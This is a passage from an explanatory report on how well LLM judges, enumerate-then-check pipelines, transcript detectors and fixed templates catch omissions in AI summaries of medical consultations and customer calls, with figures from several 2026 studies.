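3. Models found every place where the clean note stated a particular fact, then removed that fact or its main statement. In other copies, they added or altered one statement instead.
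4. A panel of models from different developers checked the new omissions and rejected 92 of 277.

This produced 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a "twin" containing one error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. The main tests used 495 pairs.

About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers deliberately kept some partial removals. Of the 293 omissions in the main tests, 150 left no trace, 86 left a fragment of the fact, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

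Each omission also gets a severity grade. An omission is critical if the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safety net, as a missing drug allergy does. It is supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is in doubt picks the lower grade. The definition of "critical" is close to the test for a consequential omission.

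Without written definitions, two models barely agreed on severity, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With the definitions, the score was 0.66, although this was for a different pair of models. A clinician who had no other part in the study later applied the definitions to 12 findings from the audit. The clinician's grades matched the existing ones on 9 findings and were within one grade on the other 3.

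### Ranking a pair and flagging one note

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The first, paired discrimination, measures whether a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin:

Paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × ties) ÷ (all pairs)

The best of the eight judges in the main experiment scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%. Counting each tie as half, its paired discrimination was about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

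But a company has only one version of each summary, so the judge has to flag it or let it pass without a flawless version for comparison. The second measure is therefore the detection rate, the share of flawed summaries that the judge flags, reported with the false alarm rate, the share of sound summaries that it flags. Both are needed because a judge could detect every omission by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

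The difference matters because a judge can rank pairs fairly well and still fail to tell whether a single note is flawed. Suppose it scores one clean note 9 and its flawed version 8, then another clean note 7 and its flawed version 6. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no cut-off score separates the flawed notes from the clean ones.

### Eight ways to ask

The eight judges used the same GPT model and differed in three ways. Each was prompted to assess either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness. Each gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers averaged.

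| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired, additions and alterations | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
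| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges were good at ranking notes with added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poor at ranking notes with omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The four faithfulness judges were not asked about omissions, so their poor results on omissions are unsurprising. The more important result is that asking about omissions made little difference.

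On single notes, the last judge in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two yes/no judges that considered completeness caught about 40% of omissions but also flagged almost a third of the clean notes.

### Why better prompts didn't help

Those two judges show the usual problem: better detection came with more false alarms. Adding completeness to the single yes/no question raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. The judge had mostly become more likely to flag any note, whether or not it left something out.

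Asking the judge eight times and averaging its answers didn't add much either. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if the judge misses the same omission every time.

Changing the prompt's wording helped slightly in one case. Composo's own commercial faithfulness judge was originally prompted not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction had no benefit. Replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the deletion alone, while the share of clean notes wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

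The researchers also tried GEPA, software that tests a prompt on examples, uses an account of what went wrong to rewrite it, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. The best rewrite of one prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. A rewritten prompt for the best judge in the table gained almost nothing on the new consultations. A company that tunes its prompt on a few dozen calls could easily mistake a gain on those calls for a real improvement.

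Fox and colleagues explain all this in much the same way as the results on poems and code. The judge can check the transcript for an invented allergy that appears in the note, but if the note omits a real allergy, asking "is anything missing?" doesn't direct the judge to any particular fact. One clue is that the winning prompt from an early GEPA trial told the judge to list the transcript's facts first and then look for each one in the note.

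### Enumerate, then check

That approach is called enumerate-then-check. The researchers built a version with separate steps, which they call the pipeline:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. In one set of tests it found about 39 per note.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the severity of the rest.
3. A judge looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
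4. A model takes a second look at the facts marked absent.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Suppose the patient says they are allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin and the note leaves this out. The judge now only has to check whether the note records a clindamycin allergy, which is much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

The pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 39.7% of those with critical omissions, and it flagged 2.7% of the clean notes. The other method, the early GEPA prompt, does the listing and checking in a single call and scores the note out of 10. It was run with a large allowance for reasoning, and a note was flagged if it scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. It detected 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of critical ones, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

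Suppose 50 out of 1,000 summaries have an omission. At these rates, both methods would miss well over half of them. The pipeline would catch about 12 and raise 26 false alarms, and the single prompt would catch about 18 and raise 59.

The pipeline costs about $0.45 a note and the single prompt about $0.05. For NatWest's 12,000 conversations a month, that would be roughly $5,400 for the pipeline or $550 for the single prompt, if calls cost the same to check as consultations. The pipeline's advantage is that its flags identify the missing fact. A reviewer can follow up on "Check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" in seconds, but has to reread the transcript to find out what is behind a score of 9.

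The list explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79 on the same notes.

The way those verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. Averaging them has the weakness described in the previous section, with clean notes scoring 95.3% and notes with an omission scoring 92.9%. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, applying a cut-off to the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about absent critical facts caught 20.6%.

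The pipeline's coverage score was poor at ranking notes with additions and alterations (0.66), because an invented statement doesn't remove any facts from the note. A company that uses such a pipeline would need a separate faithfulness check.

### Facts that appear twice

Neither method worked on the 57 notes in which a full restatement remained. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7%), about as often as it flagged clean notes.

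If the history section no longer mentions a finding but the doctor's assessment does, the correct answer to "Does the note contain this finding?" is still yes. Fox and colleagues argue that the omission still matters, because in 55 of 61 such cases the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a reader who looked for the finding where it belonged wouldn't see it.

The objection is mostly right for call summaries when the colleague reads the whole text, which is usually short. But the reply is right about colleagues who work only from the action list, as the NatWest sample showed. The obvious remedy is to check the action list separately. Fox and colleagues propose a similar check for medical notes, with a score for each section, but haven't tested it.

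### How far to trust the results

The most serious objection is that the test and the solution are too alike. The researchers built the notes by listing facts from a transcript, then found that doing the same was the best way to catch omissions. They also used some of the same models for both steps.

The team offers three pieces of evidence in reply. A cruder method that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts ranked the omission pairs about as well as the pipeline did. When the team wrote its own consultations and listed the facts in them, the listing model recovered 646 of the 650. A physician also reviewed 10 notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all 10.

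The first reply shows that the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts, but the cruder method still lists facts, so it can't fully answer the objection. The physician's 10 out of 10 verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the physician was an author of the study and because in six of the notes the pipeline had named the fact that the researchers had removed. When the same physician graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags, only one seemed critical at first, and six did after a second look with more context. All ten were clinically important, but nobody outside the team has checked whether clinicians would care about the omissions in the test, which the researchers call the main open question.

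Another objection is that the eight judges ran without reasoning and with a short limit on their answers, which the researchers chose to match the budgets of everyday evaluation. Giving one judge a large reasoning allowance raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, still well below the simpler pipeline's 0.79. Reasoning also improved the ranking of additions and alterations, so the gap between those errors and omissions didn't close. However, GEPA had to test its prompts without reasoning, so it wasn't a fair test of whether prompt search could find one that worked. The study shows that searching for a better prompt failed under tight limits, but it is weaker evidence about current models with reasoning switched on.

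The choice of model also matters. As a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still worse at detecting omissions (0.68) than additions and alterations (0.96). But when asked one plain question about faithfulness and completeness, it detected about 20% of omissions with 2% false alarms, better than any of the eight GPT judges. Flagging every note that scored below 10 would have caught 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms, but the researchers found that cut-off after seeing the scores, so these figures may overstate the judge's performance.

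On a smaller set of notes, with the false alarm rate at 2.1% for both methods, the pipeline detected 22.1% of omissions using Gemini as its checker, while Gemini as a plain judge detected 16.5%. The pipeline's advantage is modest, and it is much more expensive. With a better model, the gap could shrink further, or the pipeline could improve too. A company should test a plain question on its current model before paying for a more elaborate method.

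Finally, the cut-offs didn't transfer to real products. The researchers tried three methods on 261 notes from their audit, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 in which they had found nothing wrong.

| Method | Detection, test notes | False alarms, test notes | Detection, product notes | False alarms, product notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
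| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both detection and false alarms rose. The products' notes generally left out more facts than the test notes, which had one planted error each, so some of the alarms counted as false may be right. The audit's strict reviewers could have missed or dismissed those omissions. With a new cut-off chosen on the products' notes, the single prompt had a detection rate of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers didn't recalibrate the pipeline.

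One result from the product notes helps with the circularity objection, because nobody had planted the omissions in them. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those it named a fact that appeared to match one the audit had already identified. The figure of 34 is approximate because the researchers counted matches by shared words.

### Two tests by other groups

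In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness outside medicine. In one experiment, models saw a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". They either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. Listing scored below judging at all four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model tested. As the models got bigger, F1 scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

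The researchers also asked models to review answer keys with planted mistakes. The models found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. To notice a missing item, a reviewer has to think of it without seeing it on the page.

This supports the diagnosis of Fox and colleagues but raises a problem for their solution, enumerate-then-check, which starts with a list. If models are bad at making lists, the first step could omit the same facts as the summary did. Two other findings reduce this concern. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to almost nothing on a task with a simple rule. When models only had to write the rule as a small program, which then picked out the words, they scored about 0.99. So the difficulty is much smaller when someone can state precisely what belongs on the list.

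In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models, acting as judges, could recognise incomplete answers from medical chatbots. They compared the models' judgements with clinicians' assessments using AUC, which is like paired discrimination but compares every incomplete answer with every complete one. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is again chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

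Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more answers as incomplete. With one rating scale, the examples raised the share of incomplete answers that GPT-5 Mini caught from 39% to 57%, but it ranked answers less accurately, with its AUC falling from 0.64 to 0.58. The weaker Llama 3.3, however, ranked answers better with examples.

Even when a language model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted advice against dropping weights on the abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A company that only counts matching verdicts could think its judge works when the judge is usually finding a different problem from the one the clinician found.

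Checklists didn't solve this. When models wrote their own checklist for each question, AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. With checklists written by clinicians, it was 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues discount that result because a model had used the same checklists to decide which answers were complete.

The 0.50 does not contradict the success of enumerate-then-check, because the model was judging a chatbot's answer, which has no transcript behind it. The model had to work out from general medical knowledge what the patient needed to hear, whereas a judge of summaries can take its list from what people said. The study is therefore good independent evidence that asking about completeness in general works badly, but it is weak evidence about whether listing facts from a transcript works well.

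### From medical notes to customer calls

No published study seems to have run these tests on call summaries. The rates above will not carry over, since they changed sharply even between test notes and real notes in the same field. But a company probably still shouldn't rely on a judge that only answers "is this summary complete?", at least until it has measured how many lost triggers that judge catches.

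Call summaries are harder to check than medical notes in one way, because they leave out far more, mostly for good reason. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. A lender that checked for all 20 facts in the invented call would flag almost every summary.

But a lender doesn't need all 20 and can instead ask four questions about the transcript: does the customer express a complaint, say they can't pay, dispute a charge or record, or mention a circumstance that puts them at greater risk of harm? For each yes, the model copies out the customer's words, and a second model call checks whether a colleague could recognise that remark from the summary alone. For the invented customer call, all four answers are yes. Summaries A and B would fail all four checks.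 C would pass them, but would still need a faithfulness check to catch the wrong date.

The law also partly serves the purpose that severity grades served for medical notes. In Australia, a model doesn't need to judge whether a hardship notice matters, because the National Credit Code specifies what the lender must do. The prompt can include the definition of a complaint that applies to the company, which is more precise than "anything clinically important". The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this precision should help.

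Some remarks will still need judgement. Lloyds and Davis needed the Court of Appeal to decide whether an email was a complaint, and the hint about new tablets meets no fixed definition. For remarks like these, the model could answer "possibly" and leave the decision to a person, though this would mean more reviews.

A short list also makes it practical to judge the call in small pieces, which the models do well. The pieces need to be large enough to keep the missed callback and the late fee together.

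The first step is still the weak point. If the model that writes the summary doesn't recognise an indirect remark as a sign of payment difficulty, a similar model may not recognise it when answering the four questions. The remark would then be missing from both the summary and the list, and the check would pass. Using a different model for the check might help, but that model could miss the same remark.

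A model asked only the four narrow questions can also miss a problem that none of them covers. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a narrow task in radiology or driving left out safety-critical signals that they reported when asked an open question. Here, none of the four questions covers a customer who says the app is showing them somebody else's statements, which could be a data breach. The lender could add an open question about the transcript, such as "does the customer say anything else that needs action?" Unlike an open question about what the summary lacks, this one has an answer in the text.

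## What else can find or prevent a missing complaint?

In enumerate-then-check, a language model decides which facts matter in each call. A company could instead use its old notes to learn which facts matter, or search every transcript for complaints without looking at the summary. It could also give complaints their own place in the summary format, so that nobody has to notice when one is missing.

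### Learning from old summaries

Hospital doctors have summarised their patients' stays for decades, and each summary shows which parts of the record its writer thought worth including. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on those choices. The team, at Stanford University, used notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, 2.9 million sentences in all, and summaries that doctors wrote before AI drafting became common. The method works like this:

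1. In training, GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the notes with the doctor's summary and labels it as directly stated there (6% of sentences), indirectly reflected (31%) or absent.
2. A smaller model learns to predict the probability that a doctor would include a sentence, given the rest of the record.
3. For a new patient, this model ranks all the sentences in the notes, and the software keeps the top 100.
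4. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of the 100, and the software flags those it doesn't.

On 750 admissions not used in training, the ranking had an AUC of 0.828. GPT-5-mini, prompted to estimate the same probabilities, had 0.806. The difference means little by itself, because GPT-5-mini also produced the labels that both were scored against, and it agreed only moderately with clinicians.

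A review by two clinicians is better evidence. For 25 AI summaries, the clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from OmitEHR and the ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini decided what was important. They didn't know which system had produced which candidates. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 33% of the pipeline's. Both clinicians confirmed 28% of OmitEHR's and 7% of the pipeline's. OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of the pipeline's cost.

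The review shows how many flags were right, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Finding those would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission. An average admission had more than 200 sentences that belonged in the summary according to the labels, so the top 100 contained only about half of them. Lin and colleagues also didn't mix in any sentences that the summaries already covered, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a false alarm.

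Reviewing the flagged candidates takes time too. Ten for each of NatWest's 12,000 monthly conversations would be 120,000. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours a month, a third of the time the summaries save, so a lender would need a much shorter list.

### When the old notes left complaints out

A lender's version of this method would depend on the quality of its old call notes, just as QuestEval's learned weights depend on the quality of their training data. In *Cause for complaint* (REP 802, 2024), ASIC found that 11 Australian insurers had failed to identify 18% of their customers' complaints, and one had missed nearly half. The insurers had checked a sample of their own contact centre records from a four-day period, according to ASIC's announcement of the findings (ASIC, 2024).

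The 18% isn't the share of complaints missing from agents' notes, because an agent could have written down the customer's remark without recognising it as a complaint. But agents have less reason to write down a complaint they don't recognise.

How much this harms the model depends on which complaints are missing. If agents forget 18% of complaints at random, the model can still learn from the rest that complaints belong in a summary. The harm is greater if agents consistently leave out one kind. If they note 95% of the complaints that customers ring about but only 10% of those made in passing, the model will learn that passing complaints rarely belong in a summary. In the invented call, the model could then rank the complaint about the late fee below the date the borrower's rent goes out.

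The gaps probably follow a pattern. Some of the customers whose complaints the insurers missed had received an apology or some other outcome outside the formal process, so complaints that an agent resolves informally may be especially likely to be missed. *ASIC Pushes for Better Hardship Practices*, the law firm Hamilton Locke's summary of the regulator's review of lenders, reports that frontline staff also often failed to identify hardship notices.

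Newer notes aren't necessarily better training material. NatWest's advisers rarely edited the AI's drafts, so a model trained on the bank's recent notes would mostly learn what the previous AI tended to include. A lender could have complaints specialists correct the labels for a sample of calls before training. This takes up the specialists' time, but without it the detector is likely to miss the same remarks the agents missed.

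### Changing a fact and watching the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* requires somebody to name the fact to look for, so it doesn't have to judge which facts are important. It then tests whether the summary depends on that fact by changing it in the source. If a summary includes the fact that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools are doing well, it should fit the source less well after the figure in the source is changed to "two thirds".

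Language models can measure this fit because they assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. The steps are:

1. Choose the target fact in the source.
2. Replace it with a plausible alternative and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Have a model calculate how probable the summary is after the original source, and again after the altered one.
4. Repeat with up to three alternatives and average the results.

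The fit, *L*, is the average log probability of the summary's tokens:

*L*(summary, source) = (1 ÷ *T*) × Σ log *p*(token | source, earlier tokens)

*T* is the number of tokens in the summary, and *p* is the probability of each one. The score is the drop in fit:

Shift = *L*(summary, original source) − average *L*(summary, altered source)

A large shift in the summary's probability suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests that it doesn't. In the invented call, changing "I can't make the full payment" to "I can make the full payment" should make summary C much less probable but barely affect summary A, which covers only the date change.

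The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained the target fact, and the other was an edited copy without it, often with something vaguer in its place, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". With four small open models, the AUC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. The best method that compared only wording scored 0.640.

The AUC dropped to about 0.54 when the researchers used alterations meant for other examples, so it matters that the right fact is changed. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it. An automated audit found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, but excluding those pairs made little difference.

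Harmless rewording also shifts the probabilities, which is the bigger weakness. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the AUC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source affected the summary that omitted the fact more than the one that included it. The method also did better on quantities (0.888) than on the reasons for decisions (0.719), although these groups had only 20 and 24 pairs. The borrower's complaint is closer to a reason, since it depends on why the lender charged the fee.

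A lender would struggle to use this method. It needs the probability of every token in the summary, so one whose AI supplier returns only text would have to run a separate model. The tests also used at most 3,500 characters of each source, roughly half the length of a typical NatWest transcript.

The main limitation of *COVERAGE-TRACE* is that it can't find a complaint that nobody has identified. Once the lender knows about a complaint, it can ask a language model whether the summary mentions it. The study's closest comparison used an older 14-billion-parameter model for part of its score, so it doesn't show that *COVERAGE-TRACE* would answer that question better than a current model.

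### Searching the transcript instead of the summary

A complaint detector that reads only summaries can't recover what they left out. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (2025) describes a system that reduces each transcript to a "call driver", a short statement of the customer's main reason for calling, and bases all further analysis on it. This is a reasonable way to count the reasons people call, but the driver for the invented call would be something like "change payment date", and even a perfect detector would find no complaint in it.

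A detector that reads summaries misses the complaints they omit as well as those it fails to recognise. If the summaries keep 80% of complaints and the detector recognises 90% of those, it finds 72% of all complaints. If it reads the transcripts instead and recognises complaints equally well there, it finds 90%, however bad the summaries are.

Two companies have published results for detectors of customer vulnerability, and both count financial hardship as vulnerability. Aveni (2026), which makes call-monitoring software for financial firms, tested several models on about 500 calls between financial advisers and their clients. ContactEngine's *GenAI and Vulnerability* used 10,871 text messages from telecoms customers. In the table, precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct.

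| Detector | Material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aveni, own language model | Adviser calls | 93% | 68% |
| Aveni, older classifier | Adviser calls | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-5, tested by Aveni | Adviser calls | 67% | 73% |
| ContactEngine, trained classifier | Text messages | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4, first prompt | Text messages | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-4, revised prompt | Text messages | 94% | 97% |

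Both companies sell this kind of software, and the messages were a much easier test than calls lasting about an hour. The last row is probably too favourable because ContactEngine rewrote the prompt after looking at GPT-4's mistakes, then tested it on the same messages. In the new prompt, ContactEngine explained that being upset with the service doesn't make someone vulnerable, and that "Not Working" usually describes the broadband, not the customer.

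A lender can't work out from 68% precision alone how many false alarms to expect, because that also depends on how many calls contain a vulnerability, which Aveni's case study doesn't report. Its model wrongly flagged about 5% of calls without a vulnerability if a tenth of all calls contained one, and about 44% if half did.

The same detector would also be less precise if vulnerable customers were rarer. They sent 10% of ContactEngine's messages, and the trained classifier's precision was 93%, so it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the other messages. With that false alarm rate, its precision would fall to about 55% if only 1% of messages came from vulnerable customers.

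*What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers* (2019) describes a model that predicted which software support tickets customers would escalate, about 10,000 out of 2.5 million. The model caught 80% of the escalations, but only 1.65% of its flags were right, or about one in 60. The researchers had deliberately favoured recall, and staff could still ignore four fifths of the tickets. A lender might accept that many false alarms for hardship notices if each check took seconds, but not if someone had to replay the call.

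A reviewer can check a flag faster if the detector shows where in the conversation the remark was made. Aveni's model came within five turns of the right place only 33% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. A reviewer who can't find the remark has to search through an hour of conversation or accept the flag without checking it.

The published evidence on complaints is older. In *Prediction of User Request and Complaint in Spoken Customer-Agent Conversations*, Lackovic, Montacié and colleagues (2022) used 2,416 calls to a French health insurer. Their best detector scored 70.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is the average of the share of complaint calls it caught and the share of other calls it correctly left unflagged.

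The detector could read only 512 tokens from the beginning or end of each text, a limit current models don't have. The end of the call was slightly more useful for finding complaints, and the beginning for identifying the customer's request. This fits the idea that people raise complaints after dealing with what they rang about. But the researchers treated the agents' tags as the correct answers, so if the detector found a complaint the agent had missed, it would have been counted as an error.

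Detectors also depend on the recording and the transcript. iTnews' *ASIC plan for AI snoops on insurance calls strains hearing* reports that the regulator saw great potential in automatically analysing life insurance sales calls, but only if insurers recorded them at higher quality. In *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022), experts wrote search rules for the output of one speech recogniser. The rules caught less when the researchers switched to a recogniser that generally made fewer errors, because the experts had fitted them to the old transcripts. Language models should cope better with this, but a company should still retest its detector after changing the transcription service.

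### What false alarms cost

A detector shouldn't log complaints by itself. Each false alarm would start a deadline and might send a customer a formal letter about a complaint they never made. It would also add to the firm's complaint count, which Australia's regulator publishes. ASIC's *Internal dispute resolution data dashboard* warns that a firm with good systems may report more complaints than a comparable firm, so a high count isn't necessarily a bad sign. Some managers will still want to keep it low. Firms should have a person confirm each flag rather than make the detector less sensitive.

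Flags for vulnerability carry a different risk because they create a list of people who may be ill, bereaved or in debt, and some will be on it by mistake. Deleting rejected flags promptly and limiting who can see the rest would reduce that risk, but without a record of rejected flags, a company will find it harder to work out why its detector makes mistakes.

### A fixed template at NatWest

A company can also prevent some omissions by giving each trigger a required field in the summary. NatWest's system uses a fixed template, though not for this purpose. Its six themes, which the bank chose in a workshop with advisers, are actions, hard facts, soft facts, queries and status, financial objectives, and portfolio position. An illness could go under soft facts and a dispute under queries, but no theme is specifically for complaints, hardship or vulnerability.

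Gupta and colleagues report that advisers rated more than 150 summaries and gave 85% of them the top mark. Software for detecting invented content caught all 6 examples in a test set and wrongly flagged 1 of 70 sound examples. The bank compared its AI summaries with 200 notes that staff had typed, but it described those notes as highly inconsistent. It also monitors how often each theme appears, which could reveal that a theme has disappeared from the summaries.

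None of these figures measures how many complaints the summaries kept, and the bank didn't compare its template with a prompt without themes. The paper is good evidence that a bank can run a fixed template at scale and that advisers like the results, but not that a template prevents consequential omissions.

In the pilot, however, some summaries included the phrase "No Financial Information Present" even though the expected content was there. This happened mostly when nobody had mentioned a specific sum of money. The bank changed the prompt to fix it. A complaints field could fail in the same way if the model wrote "none" whenever the customer didn't use the word "complaint".

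### Fields and quotations for the invented call

For the invented call, a lender could require four fields, each with a quotation and a link to the moment in the recording. Unlike BlindSpot's corrective prompt, these fields ask for each trigger by name. If the model fills them in correctly, the form looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Customer's words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Yes | "I got a late fee because nobody rang me back like you promised" | 3:12 |
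| Hardship notice | Yes | "I can't make the full payment this month or next" | 2:05 |
| Dispute | Yes | "I never made that payment" | 4:40 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Yes | "I've been off work with depression" | 1:58 |

The quotations take 34 words, so they would fit within NatWest's limit for a short call. A simple program can also catch misquotations by checking that the exact words occur in the transcript. But a quotation can pass this check and still mislead. For example, "I got a late fee" leaves out the missed callback that makes the remark a complaint.

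The model also needs an option between "yes" and "none". *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024) tested a prompt on police reports. The prompt asks for quotations as evidence, then a verdict of positive, inconclusive or negative, and gives examples of what belongs in each category. With similar categories, the model could mark "I've started new tablets and I keep losing track of things" as "possible", and a colleague could ask about it on the next call.

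Models don't always fill in forms correctly. In slides on a language model for finance, Birch (2025) reports that a small model extracted facts about clients from adviser calls with only 64% accuracy. A larger or newer model would probably do better, and four narrow fields may be easier than a full record of a client's finances. But somebody still has to check the entries. In a second case study, on software that turns calls into tables, Aveni describes manual checking as slow, expensive and hard to scale. If NatWest's advisers spent 20 seconds confirming four fields after each call, that would take about 67 hours a month.

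Quotations may also retain more health data than a lender needs. Quoting "I've been off work with depression" shows the diagnosis to everyone who opens the file. The entry could leave out the diagnosis but include an instruction to ask about support, with a link to the exact words that only some staff can open. The link will stop working when the company deletes the recording, so the entry has to make sense without it.

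### The trouble with "none found"

When a complaint field is empty, the reader can't tell whether the model found nothing or didn't check. An explicit "none found" removes that doubt but can falsely reassure the reader. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 calls contain a complaint, and the field catches 45 of them with no false alarms. It shows "none found" for the other 955 calls, 5 of which do contain a complaint. "None found" is therefore right 99.5% of the time, even though the field misses one complaint in ten.

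Even a broken field that always read "none found" would be right 95% of the time, so staff who spot-checked a few entries would probably find nothing wrong and soon stop looking. The wording should at least be limited to what the software checked, such as "automatic check found no complaint in the transcript" rather than "customer had no complaint", which the software can't establish.

A separate detector run on the transcript gives some protection against a wrong "none". If the form for the invented call showed "none found" under disputes but the detector flagged "I never made that payment", the lender could send the mismatch to a reviewer.

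Reviewing only the calls that the detector flags and the form doesn't takes less time than reviewing every flag. Suppose the form catches 40 of the 50 complaints in 1,000 calls, and the detector catches 90% of complaints with a false alarm rate of 5%. If their mistakes are independent, the detector finds 9 of the 10 complaints that the form missed and raises about 48 false alarms. At three minutes per call, a reviewer would spend just under three hours on these 57 or so calls to recover nine complaints.

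The form and the detector will sometimes miss the same indirect remark, especially if they use similar models. Neither would detect that speech recognition had dropped the "never" from the borrower's dispute.

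## How can a test for lost complaints, hardship notices and disputes be built?

No public test seems to measure trigger recall on customer calls, so a company that wants to know its miss rate has to build its own. It can put a known complaint or hardship notice into an ordinary call, have the system summarise the call, and check whether the summary includes the remark. The hard parts are making the calls realistic and deciding what counts as including it.

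### What public material offers

HELM, Stanford's collection of public tests for language models, includes a test of call-centre summaries. Eight models summarised 240 transcripts and were scored on faithfulness, relevance and coherence. Seven had perfect scores on all three, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had 0.999 on two, so the results can't help a lender choose between models.

None of those scores measures completeness. Even relevance, which HELM defines as whether the summary includes "only important information", penalises a summary for including trivia but not for omitting a complaint. Summary A of the invented call could therefore get full marks.

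The September 2024 version (Stanford, 2024) also had a set of real call transcripts and a score called "key points recall", which, judging by its name, concerns completeness. Stanford (2025) left both out of the February 2025 release, which covers only calls between employees and their company's IT helpdesk. The overall scores for 15 models on these calls range from 0.75 to 0.82, but requests for a new password don't contain hardship notices. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that the project went into maintenance mode in June 2026, with no new official evaluations planned.

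TweetSumm, one of the datasets in the omission study by Zou and colleagues, contains conversations with real customers. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on dialogue summarisation, describes it as 1,100 support exchanges from Twitter, averaging about ten turns. Each comes with three summaries made of text copied from the exchange and three that people wrote, which average only 36 tokens. People usually contact a company on Twitter because something has gone wrong, so the complaint tends to be the main topic, not an aside. They are also unlikely to discuss their debts in public.

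*CSDS* (2021), a Chinese customer-service dataset, has separate summaries for each speaker and each topic. Separate customer summaries would be useful here because trigger statements come from the customer's side. But *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of such datasets, lists both CSDS and TweetSumm as text chats without audio, so neither can be used to test what speech recognition loses.

The CFPB publishes complaints that consumers send it, including their own accounts of what happened if they consent. These narratives are a good source of the words people use about late fees and debts they don't recognise. But each one is entirely a written complaint, not part of an ordinary call, and has no summary to check. People who fill in a government form have also decided to complain, unlike the borrower in the invented call, who only rang to move a payment date.

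### Writing the inventory

A lender should start with a list of the triggers that apply to it, written by someone who knows the rules and finished before anyone looks at the summaries. An Australian lender's entry for a hardship notice could read:

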